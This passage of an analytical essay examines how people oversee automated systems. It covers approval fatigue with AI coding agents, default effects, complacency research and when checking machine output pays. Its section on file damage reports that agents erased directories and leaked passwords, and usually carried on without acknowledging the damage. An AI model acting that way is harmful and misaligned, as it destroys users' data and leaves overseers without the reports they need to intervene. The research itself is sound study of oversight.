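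Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger either. Anthropic found that the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar order when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65 per cent said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An experienced user may be watching closely for wasted effort but hardly checking for harm.

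Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted agents more autonomy reported approving actions without close review more often, but did not use more safeguards, as would be expected if they were exchanging one form of oversight for another. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Respondents described their own behaviour at a single time, so the survey can't show how anyone's method of oversight changed.

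The survey also shows that people can be careful in one task and not in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference well within chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70 per cent against 43 per cent), even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long they had used agents.

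*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

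Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before, so they read the drop in comments as a sign of reflexive approval. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong. Better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. The study has no measure of code quality, and all the agents received updates during the period, as its authors acknowledge. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, the reviewers approved only 42 per cent of the changes, compared with the 97 per cent for permission prompts.

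To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know when people interrupt as well as how often. Suppose one turn in a hundred contains a harmful action. A user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns should stop most of the harmful actions if she is watching for harm, but only about 9 per cent of them if her interruptions have nothing to do with harm. An experimenter could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in users' own projects, with their general consent, and record whether they step in before the action would have taken effect. Following the same users from their first session would keep the result from being distorted when dissatisfied users leave. The experiment with paid testers included a planted command of this kind, but only in single sessions with manual approval.

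### How practitioners describe it

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about the main findings. In the survey, 33.6 per cent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

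The first of these remarks fits habit or habituation. The second describes a drawback the speaker has weighed, and other answers also suggest deliberate choices. Three in four respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Some checked less carefully because the agent was working inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Approval that depends on the stakes is not purely automatic, or at least the person notices some cues that interrupt the habit.

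However, people may not describe this accurately. Nearly half of the respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, but people acting from habit are poor judges of how little they deliberated. The paid testers' behavior suggests that people don't always recognize a dangerous command as an exception, even when it is plainly worded.

Because users approve requests from a mixture of motives, Salerno and colleagues see a problem with some proposed permission systems, which learn from a user's past decisions and answer later requests on her behalf. If she clicked "allow" a hundred times out of fatigue or haste, such a system would treat the clicks as a preference and go on approving after she had rested and would have looked more closely.

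### When agents damage files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports range from flaws that had not yet hurt anyone to erased home directories and leaked passwords. The researchers classed the user's review of the agent's actions as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, so at most 25 could involve only a prompt that someone saw and approved.

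Routine approval may still have led people to switch the prompts off. Someone who has approved everything for weeks sees little to lose by making approval automatic. But when the damage occurred, there was no approval click that habit could explain. The decision that mattered was her earlier one to change the setting.

In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A developer who read every word of this prompt would be no safer than one who clicked through it. Breaking the habit of routine approval would help only if developers could see what the command would do, either in the prompt or in something they could easily open from it.

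The reports also bear on whether users will watch the agent and step in. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the damage could not be fully repaired. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases, so a user who relied on the agent's own updates would often have had no cue to interrupt. Nobody can estimate from these reports how risky auto-approval is, because people post about lost files and not about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

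### What routine reliance does to skill

Stepping in at the right moment takes skill, and people who rely on a machine every day get less practice at working without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, doctors did examinations with or without the software depending on the date.

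The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

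The comparison is observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. The study covers 1,382 examinations from the later period, including those with AI, and 795 from the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier or more hurried. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier unaided rate. If the software helped at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that conditions had worsened, but the rate could also have been low because doctors searched less carefully when they expected help.

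Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have acquired a habit. Once used to the software drawing a box around each suspicious patch, they may scan the rest of the picture lightly, even when the software is off. Such a habit should fade fairly quickly after the software is permanently removed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Measuring detection rates over several weeks without AI and recording where the doctors look would help to distinguish the two. A firmer test of the whole effect would be to have some doctors use the software and others work without it, then compare both groups unaided over the same months.

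Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Failing to gain understanding is different from losing expertise, but it could leave the next generation of reviewers less able to judge what they approve. Some developers already guard against this. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

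## Defaults: accepting what is already chosen

If every file opens with "confirm" already selected, even a new caseworker with no habit of confirming flags may confirm more of them than she would if nothing were selected. The selected option is a default, which takes effect unless she changes it.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a scheme from earlier research that attributes the effect of defaults to three mechanisms: ease, endorsement and endowment.

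Ease concerns the effort of switching away from the default, which may involve paperwork, a phone call or just some thought. A person who takes this effort into account will keep the default unless the alternative is enough of an improvement to justify it. Some people save further effort by asking only whether the default is good enough, without comparing it with the other options.

Endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it. Defaults should therefore have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this.

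Endowment means that the default becomes the reference point, so that changing it feels like giving something up. Suppose that switching brings a gain *g* in one respect and a loss *l* in another, and that losses weigh λ times as much as gains. The person then switches only if

*g* > λ × *l*.

If she had started from the other option, she would switch only if *l* > λ × *g*. If losses count double, she keeps whichever option she was given unless *g* or *l* is more than twice the other.

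It is sensible to keep a default to save effort when the options are nearly alike or the choice matters little, and to treat it as advice when whoever set it knows more and wants the same outcome. Endowment is harder to defend, because the same person with the same information would choose differently if the other option had been the default. All three lead people to keep the default, so an observer cannot tell from the choice alone which one led to it.

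### Organ donation

The best-known example comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who compared European countries in 2003. In some, people become organ donors only by registering, while in others the law presumes consent unless they register an objection. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports the result as a difference of nearly 60 percentage points in donor registration. Registration was 12 per cent in Germany, for example, and 99.98 per cent in Austria.

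Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82 per cent agreed when donating was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was the default, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. Participants could change the default with one click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

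People who started as donors ended up as donors about as often as people who were asked to choose without a default. The gap between the two default groups therefore came mainly from the non-donor default, which held back many people who would otherwise have agreed. A default can match people's preferences or override them, and telling which requires a comparison with people who had to choose for themselves.

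The chart of European countries has no such comparison. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, praised the research but called a popular author's presentation of the chart misleading, especially the axis label "Effective Consent Percentage". In a country with presumed consent, this percentage counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never heard of the register.

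Registration does not always lead to donation, because relatives may object, doctors may hesitate to act on a default, and there may be no suitable recipient. When Johnson and Goldstein analysed actual donations from 1991 to 2001, allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, presumed consent was associated with a 16 per cent increase, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. This is a worthwhile increase, but far smaller than the difference in registration rates. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that procure organs.

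### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and apparently smaller for environmental choices. The meta-analysis compares one default with the other, so the 27-point difference doesn't measure how far either moves people from what they would choose without a default.

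Two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would activate the mechanisms of ease, endorsement and endowment. Effects were larger in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. The ratings left most of the variation in effects unexplained. The result for ease is weak evidence against it, because few of the studies deliberately made switching harder. Institutions do this in practice. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

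Averages of this kind are too high if researchers publish only the studies that found an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this. One of their tests even suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, although they advised caution because the results varied so much.

The dispute over publication bias concerns the wider literature on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect size of 0.43. In an early version of their paper, defaults had the largest effect of nine techniques, at 0.62. The team reported moderate publication bias but based its conclusions on the unadjusted average.

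Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines several models of how unfavourable results go missing and gives more weight to those that best predict the published results.

| Type of nudge | Average effect before adjustment | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
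| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |

The adjusted data favour an average effect of zero for information and assistance. They are inconclusive for structure, where the interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structure rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

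Critics object to averaging such different studies at all. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) found that the food "nudge" with the largest effect in the data came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when portions were 50% larger. The scientist who ran the study replied that it involved no nudging. Joe, Leif and Uri also doubted the adjusted figures, which imply that nudges have no effect on financial decisions. They found this implausible because one study in that group tested a default for car insurance.

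Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions a statistical assumption behind the adjustment, that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. A refit of the main model gave a standard deviation of about 0.3 around the near-zero average, which implies that about 45 per cent of nudges have negative true effects and about one in five have true effects above 0.3. Yet 91 per cent of the observed results were positive. The published results cannot establish whether researchers left a great many negative results unpublished or whether most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones.

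The evidence for defaults holds up better in this dispute than the evidence for most nudges. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also obtained adjusted averages near zero, but named defaults as an exception. This is hardly independent confirmation, since their evidence for the exception is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and Goldstein co-authored the 2022 paper. Joe and colleagues suggest that publication bias could even run the other way for defaults, because researchers may not test an effect that is already well known.

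Neither reanalysis gave a separate adjusted estimate for defaults, so the average of 27 points may be too high. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos in which nudges in general raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but by 1.4 points in government trials run by two nudge units. Good evidence shows that a default can change many people's choices, but the average is a poor guide to how much a particular default will change them in a given office.

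### When a machine's answer is the default

Strictly speaking, a flag is a default only if it takes effect when the caseworker does nothing, for instance if the software stops the payment unless she clears the claim within five days. In many systems nothing happens until she clicks. But if confirming takes one click and clearing requires a written reason, she will confirm unless she makes an extra effort. It makes sense to call this a default too, although she does act. A pre-filled risk score or a diagnosis already entered in a patient's record can work the same way.

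Professional training is unlikely to remove the effect of defaults. Joe and colleagues mention a study in which defaults strongly affected whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. Telling people about the default may not help much either. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review that covers research on nudges, reports that people respond to a nudge whether or not it is disclosed, and whether they decide automatically or deliberately. Their response depends, however, on whether they already wanted the option.

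All three mechanisms could affect the caseworker. Writing the reason takes effort. She may also take the pre-selected answer as a sign that her managers consider the software reliable, which would be sensible if they had based the default on its measured accuracy. But they may have chosen it to save time, or left it as the supplier delivered it, without intending it as advice. Once the file is marked "suspect", clearing it can feel like giving up a protection against fraud. Similarly, a court that presumes a computer was working properly leaves the other side to show that it was not.

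The effort mechanism raises a further problem here because the person who saves the effort is not the one harmed by the error. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to write a reason for overriding a flag. That is trivial compared with months without income, so if she counted the claimant's loss as her own, she would write the reason whenever she seriously doubted a flag. But if the office judges her by the number of files she closes, she does better by confirming the flag. Her choice may be reasonable given her incentives and still be bad for the claimant, and the office set both the incentives and the form.

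### The effect of one extra step

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the effort required to disagree. This is the experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*. Online workers checked figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time, with a figure "according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

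Half the workers could reject a suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. Both groups saw the same kind of suggestion with the same attribution, so the experiment varied the effort of rejecting it while keeping endorsement roughly constant. Few of the studies in the meta-analysis of defaults had done this. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

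Workers who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The paper's abstract presents the result as evidence of cognitive shortcuts, but the text describes only "a weak tendency" to avoid work by reporting fewer errors.

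Avoiding work is also only one possible explanation. A worker who has to supply the right figure must look for it, and may discover that the suggestion was correct. That would explain why this group rejected fewer correct suggestions. It explains less well why they missed more errors, unless some suspected a mistake, could not find the right figure and gave up. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions themselves influenced people.

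Other parts of the experiment suggest that effort was not the main obstacle. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Removing the extra step would not help workers who cannot recognise the error.

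Workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong were not noticeably more suspicious of the next seven than workers whose first three were all right. They may have judged each table afresh, as Beck and colleagues suggest, or three errors may have been too few to change their existing view of AI.

The small gain in accuracy would be little reassurance in a benefits office, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 flags are right and 50 are wrong. Without a required reason, caseworkers mistakenly clear 95 of the right flags and confirm 20 of the wrong ones, making 115 errors. With a required reason, they clear 38 of the right flags and confirm 25 of the wrong ones, making 63 errors. Accuracy rises from 88.5 to 93.7 per cent, but five more people wrongly lose their payments. Whether the requirement is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to stop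 a payment wrongly than to let a wrong payment continue.

### Cookie banners: preference, effort or design

Citizens face a similar arrangement in cookie banners, which ask for permission to store information that can be used to track them. EU law does not treat silence or a pre-ticked box as consent, so strictly speaking, the default is refusal. But many banners cover the page until the visitor answers, and they offer "accept all" on the first screen and refusal only on a later one, so the easiest way to reach the page is to accept.

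Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested consent pop-up designs in a field experiment with 40 participants, reported in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

Moving a button does not change what people think of tracking, so a preference for tracking cannot explain the additional consent. The designer decides how much effort a refusal takes, so effort and design are not competing explanations. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if people take the shortest way to the page.

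Not all of the remaining consent reflects preference, since habit and the fear of losing access can play a part, as in other consent dialogs. The closest equivalent to Johnson and Goldstein's group without a default would be a banner with two equally prominent buttons and a clear statement that the site works the same either way. Acceptance on such a banner would be better evidence of what people want, though still weak if they don't understand what the tracking involves. When refusing takes more steps than accepting, the acceptance rate mainly reflects the design and should not count as evidence that visitors agree.

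Accepting can still be reasonable for the visitor. If refusing takes ten seconds longer and she gets twenty banners a day, refusing them all takes her about twenty extra hours a year, for a benefit she cannot see. She may object to tracking and still decide that refusing is not worth the time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people refuse cookies with a single click, and requiring websites to respect a choice people set once in their browser. One-click refusal would remove most of the extra effort of refusing, so a fall in acceptance would give some idea of how much that effort had mattered. A browser setting would save people from answering every banner, but it would need a default, and many people would probably keep the one the browser's maker chose.

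## Complacency: how much checking is enough

A caseworker who decides every flag herself, with no option preselected, still has to choose how many files to open. If she opens one in five, her manager may call her complacent. She is complacent only if she should be opening more, and researchers have found the right number much harder to establish than the number of errors people miss.

Early definitions of complacency described a state of mind. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used NASA's definition, "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Self-satisfaction is hard to observe, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, set three observable conditions for complacency: a person is monitoring automation, she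 checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

Under this definition, a self-satisfied operator who checks often enough is not complacent. An operator who checks far too little is also not complacent in a month when nothing goes wrong, so the label depends partly on luck. The definition also leaves open how much checking is enough.

### Watching gauges while flying

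In the 1993 experiment, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a PC in four half-hour sessions. They steered with a joystick to keep the aircraft inside a rectangle, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel levels in two tanks within limits, and watched four engine gauges. An automatic routine normally reset any gauge that showed an abnormal value. When the routine failed, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct the fault by hand.

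Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The automated routine corrected 87.5 per cent of them at its high setting, leaving two for the participant, and 56.25 per cent at its low setting, leaving seven. The setting stayed constant for some participants and switched every ten minutes for others. A difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation. Participants with a constant setting detected 33 per cent of the routine's failures, while those with a changing setting detected 82 per cent.

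When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks competed for their attention. People whose automation periodically got worse had a reason to keep checking it, which the others lacked.

Competition between tasks may also explain why an earlier study found no sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone gave people only one task, monitoring a simulated air traffic display, with or without an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those with the aid caught the conflicts about as well as those without it.

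Automation that fails at least twice every ten minutes is also much less reliable than a real autopilot, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once. People with several tasks often missed the failure, especially late in the session. The increase in misses may not be due to complacency, because people who watch for rare events tend to get worse at it over time even without automation.

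Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. The first conclusion has the firmest support here, because the 1993 experiment tested people both with and without competing tasks.

### Missed failures and missed checks

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. Suppose a failed gauge stays abnormal for 10 seconds, and the other tasks are demanding enough that the best plan is to check the gauges every 15 seconds. An operator who follows this plan perfectly will miss one failure in three. To show that she is complacent, an experimenter has to work out the best rate of checking and show that she checked less often.

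Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this. They repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people and tracked their eye movements, and then calculated how often the participants should have looked at each display. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display. They assumed that each look takes one second and that a person can watch only one display at a time, so

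*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

Each task has an error score, which falls from 1 if the operator never looks at the display to 0 if she looks at nothing else. For the gauges, the score is the share of automation failures that she misses. For steering and fuel, it is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel level is out of bounds. To estimate how steeply each score falls, the researchers had people look at a display in time with a metronome, at several rates, and recorded how well they did. The best strategy, which minimizes the sum of the three scores, was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

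In the replication, people whose automation was constantly at the high setting detected the fewest failures. They also looked at the gauges less often than the others, and their monitoring fell significantly short of the optimum. Their monitoring got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as everyone else's. Although the overall results look like complacency, Bagheri and Jamieson took the later improvement as evidence against it, because complacency is supposed to grow as people spend more time with reliable automation.

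That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Each of the four conditions had only about six people, and the change in overall cost across the blocks did not reach the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.09). Parasuraman and Manzey's later definition also does not require complacency to grow. This group met all three parts of that definition in the early blocks, because it was monitoring automation, looked less often than the optimum and missed more failures.

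The group also kept missing more failures even after its members got better at looking at the gauges. Perhaps they looked without taking in what they saw, which an eye tracker cannot detect. A single glance might also not be enough, because a gauge that the routine is about to reset looks the same as one it will not reset.

The 1993 study found that people generally detected failures poorly when the automation's reliability was constant, which suggests that they need to see reliability change to stay alert. In the replication, however, people with constantly low reliability did much better than those with constantly high reliability, so frequent failures seem to be enough to keep people alert.

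The model's most surprising result is that the best rate of looking hardly depends on how reliable the automation is. This is largely because Bagheri and Jamieson scored the gauges by the *share* of failures missed, so missing every failure counts the same whether there are two or seven. Since failures come at random, catching a given share takes the same number of looks in either case. The researchers chose this scoring because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. But if each missed failure does the same amount of damage, missing both of the reliable routine's failures is less than a third as bad as missing all seven of the other's. An operator who wants to limit the damage should then look at the reliable routine less often, so some of the apparent neglect would be sensible.

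### A label or an explanation

Other critics object to the word "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific one. They argued that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

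Dekker (2015) argued in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's review is circular. The model links complacency to biased attention and to a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The circularity is easiest to see after an accident, when an investigator says that an operator missed a failure because he was complacent, then cites the missed failure as evidence of his complacency.

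In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier criticism. They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are sound scientific concepts because researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, distinguish them from performance, and test claims about them. These three concepts do not include complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel had used as their main example.

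Still, researchers can avoid this circularity if they treat complacency as a rate of checking. They have to measure checking separately from misses and decide how much checking is enough before they know the outcome. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye tracking met the first condition, and their results could have shown that people were looking often enough. This approach is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's own recommendation to study characteristics of performance instead of inferred states of mind.

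Accident investigators rarely have such measurements, yet they often use the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, describes a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers since 2005. Investigators had listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 per cent of them. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back from its work site while trains were running, and nothing happened. After lunch the team did the same without having the line blocked. Everyone involved agreed that complacency had played a part.

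The team had no automation to monitor, so calling it complacent stretches the word in the way Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. We can say without that word that the team was wrong to treat one uneventful walk as evidence that the walk was safe. If one such walk in a hundred ended in a near miss, 99 teams in a hundred would have had the same reassuring experience.

In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, the consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two questions about risk. Did the person fail to see the risk, or did they see it and accept it? Someone who failed to see it needs better information, while someone who accepted it may have been weighing it against something the investigator overlooked, such as a deadline.

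Moray and Inagaki also cautioned that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that designers automate a task because a machine does it more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge added that people cannot monitor well without skill in the task, because they would not know what to look for.

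Hollnagel and Dekker also distinguish work as planners imagine it from work as people do it. A standard for checking describes imagined work, and nobody may be able to meet it. Even the optimum in the flight simulator assumes that the operator never takes her eyes off the screen, although she has to look down at the keyboard to control the pumps. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treat it as a point of reference, not a target. If an office expects caseworkers to read every file in full but allows two minutes for each, its standard makes them all complacent by definition.

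### What a check is worth

A fairer standard compares what a check costs with what it can be expected to save. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the benefits office also uses software to calculate how much each claimant should receive, and a caseworker can recalculate the amount before the office pays it. A wrong payment causes a loss of £500, a check takes £5 of her time, and she finds 80 per cent of errors when she looks for them. Dividing both sides of the rule by *d* × *L* gives the lowest error rate at which checking pays:

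*p* > 5 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.0125,

or 1.25 per cent. That is one wrong payment in 80.

If the software gets 1 per cent of payments wrong, checking 1,000 of them costs £5,000 and finds eight of the ten errors, which saves £4,000, so the office does better not to check. Ten claimants then receive the wrong amount. An investigator who looks into any of these cases will find that nobody read the file, but nobody was complacent by this standard. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the same checks would find 16 errors and save £8,000, and skipping them would be a mistake.

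The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an error costs £50,000 because a family loses its home, checking is worth the cost when more than one payment in 8,000 is wrong. A very reliable machine can therefore still need a check on every case. If two operators skip the same number of checks on equally reliable machines, one may be careless and the other not, because their errors lead to different losses.

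How well the check works matters just as much. If the file contains so little information that the caseworker can find only one error in ten, the threshold for a loss of £500 rises from 1.25 to 10 per cent. If the file contains nothing that would expose an error, no error rate justifies the check, though the error rate may justify getting a better file. The chance of finding an error can also fall as errors become rarer, because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see, and this further reduces the value of each check.

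The rule leaves out the harm done when a caseworker changes a correct amount to a wrong one. It also treats all cases as equally likely to be wrong, so following it means checking either everything or nothing. A caseworker may know that the software makes more mistakes with claimants whose hours change every week. If it gets 6 per cent of those payments wrong and 0.5 per cent of the rest, she should check the claimants with irregular hours and leave the others. A manager who sees only that she opens one file in ten cannot tell whether she is following this policy or being lazy unless he looks at which files she opens.

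Innes-Jones's distinction fits the rule well. A person who fails to see a risk underestimates *p* or *L*, while one who accepts a risk may estimate both correctly and still find that checking is not worth it to her.

### When the reviewer bears little of the loss

As with the written reason for overriding a flag, the caseworker may bear the whole cost of a check while others bear most of the loss from an error. Suppose only a tenth of the loss from a wrong payment reaches her, say through complaints and rework. From her point of view, *L* is £50, and checking pays only if

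*p* > 5 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.125.

Her threshold is an error rate of 12.5 per cent, ten times the threshold for everyone together. As the software improves, she will stop checking when one payment in eight is still wrong, although for everyone together the checks remain worthwhile until only one in 80 is. The table shows the result of checking 1,000 payments at three error rates.

| Error rate | Errors found | Loss avoided | Net result for everyone | Net result for the caseworker |
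|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | £4,000 | −£1,000 | −£4,600 |
| 5% | 40 | £20,000 | +£15,000 | −£3,000 |
| 15% | 120 | £60,000 | +£55,000 | +£1,000 |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, a caseworker who stops checking saves herself trouble worth £3,000 but costs everyone combined £15,000. She may judge both the software and the risk accurately, and telling her to be more vigilant would mean asking her to work against her own interests every day.

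The gap comes from the ratio of *c* to *L*, so the office could close it by changing either one. If it allowed time for checks, so that she bore only a tenth of their cost, her threshold would return to 1.25 per cent even if her share of the loss stayed the same.

### When nobody sees the errors

The rule also assumes that the caseworker knows the error rate, which she learns mainly by checking. Suppose she rightly stops checking when the rate is 1 per cent. A year later the supplier updates the software, and the rate rises to 5 per cent. She should start checking again, but she no longer opens the files where she would see the errors. Some claimants will complain, but those whom the office overpays have little reason to, and others will not know what they were due. The analyst who gave up on fraud flags after a run of false alarms was in a similar position, although she had lost faith in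 the software, whereas the caseworker trusts it too much.

This mistake needs no smugness or boredom. A person who follows the rule exactly, using last year's error rate, will make it.

Checking a few payments at random would protect her against an unnoticed rise in the error rate at little cost. If she checks 50 out of every 1,000 while the error rate is 1 per cent, the checks cost £250 and save £200 on average, a loss of £50. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent and she does not notice, the missing checks cost everyone £15,000 per 1,000 payments. Even if such a rise is fairly unlikely, £50 is a reasonable price for detecting it.

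It takes time to detect a rise in the error rate from small samples, though. If 5 per cent of files contain an error and she has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, she will find an error in one check in 25 on average. The chance of finding none in 50 checks is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13 per cent, and after 100 checks it is below 2 per cent. Finding one error is also weak evidence of a rise, because she would find at least one in a third of samples of 50 even if the rate were still 1 per cent. If she checks more files for a while after a doubtful result, she can find out whether the rate has risen before most of the damage has occurred. Planted test cases, whose right answers the office already knows, can speed this up.

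The standard for how much to check therefore has to include some checks that the errors they catch wouldn't justify. A caseworker who never opens a file checks too little, even if the software is excellent. She may have been right about every payment so far, but she has no way of knowing when that changes.

### When it is more rational to defer

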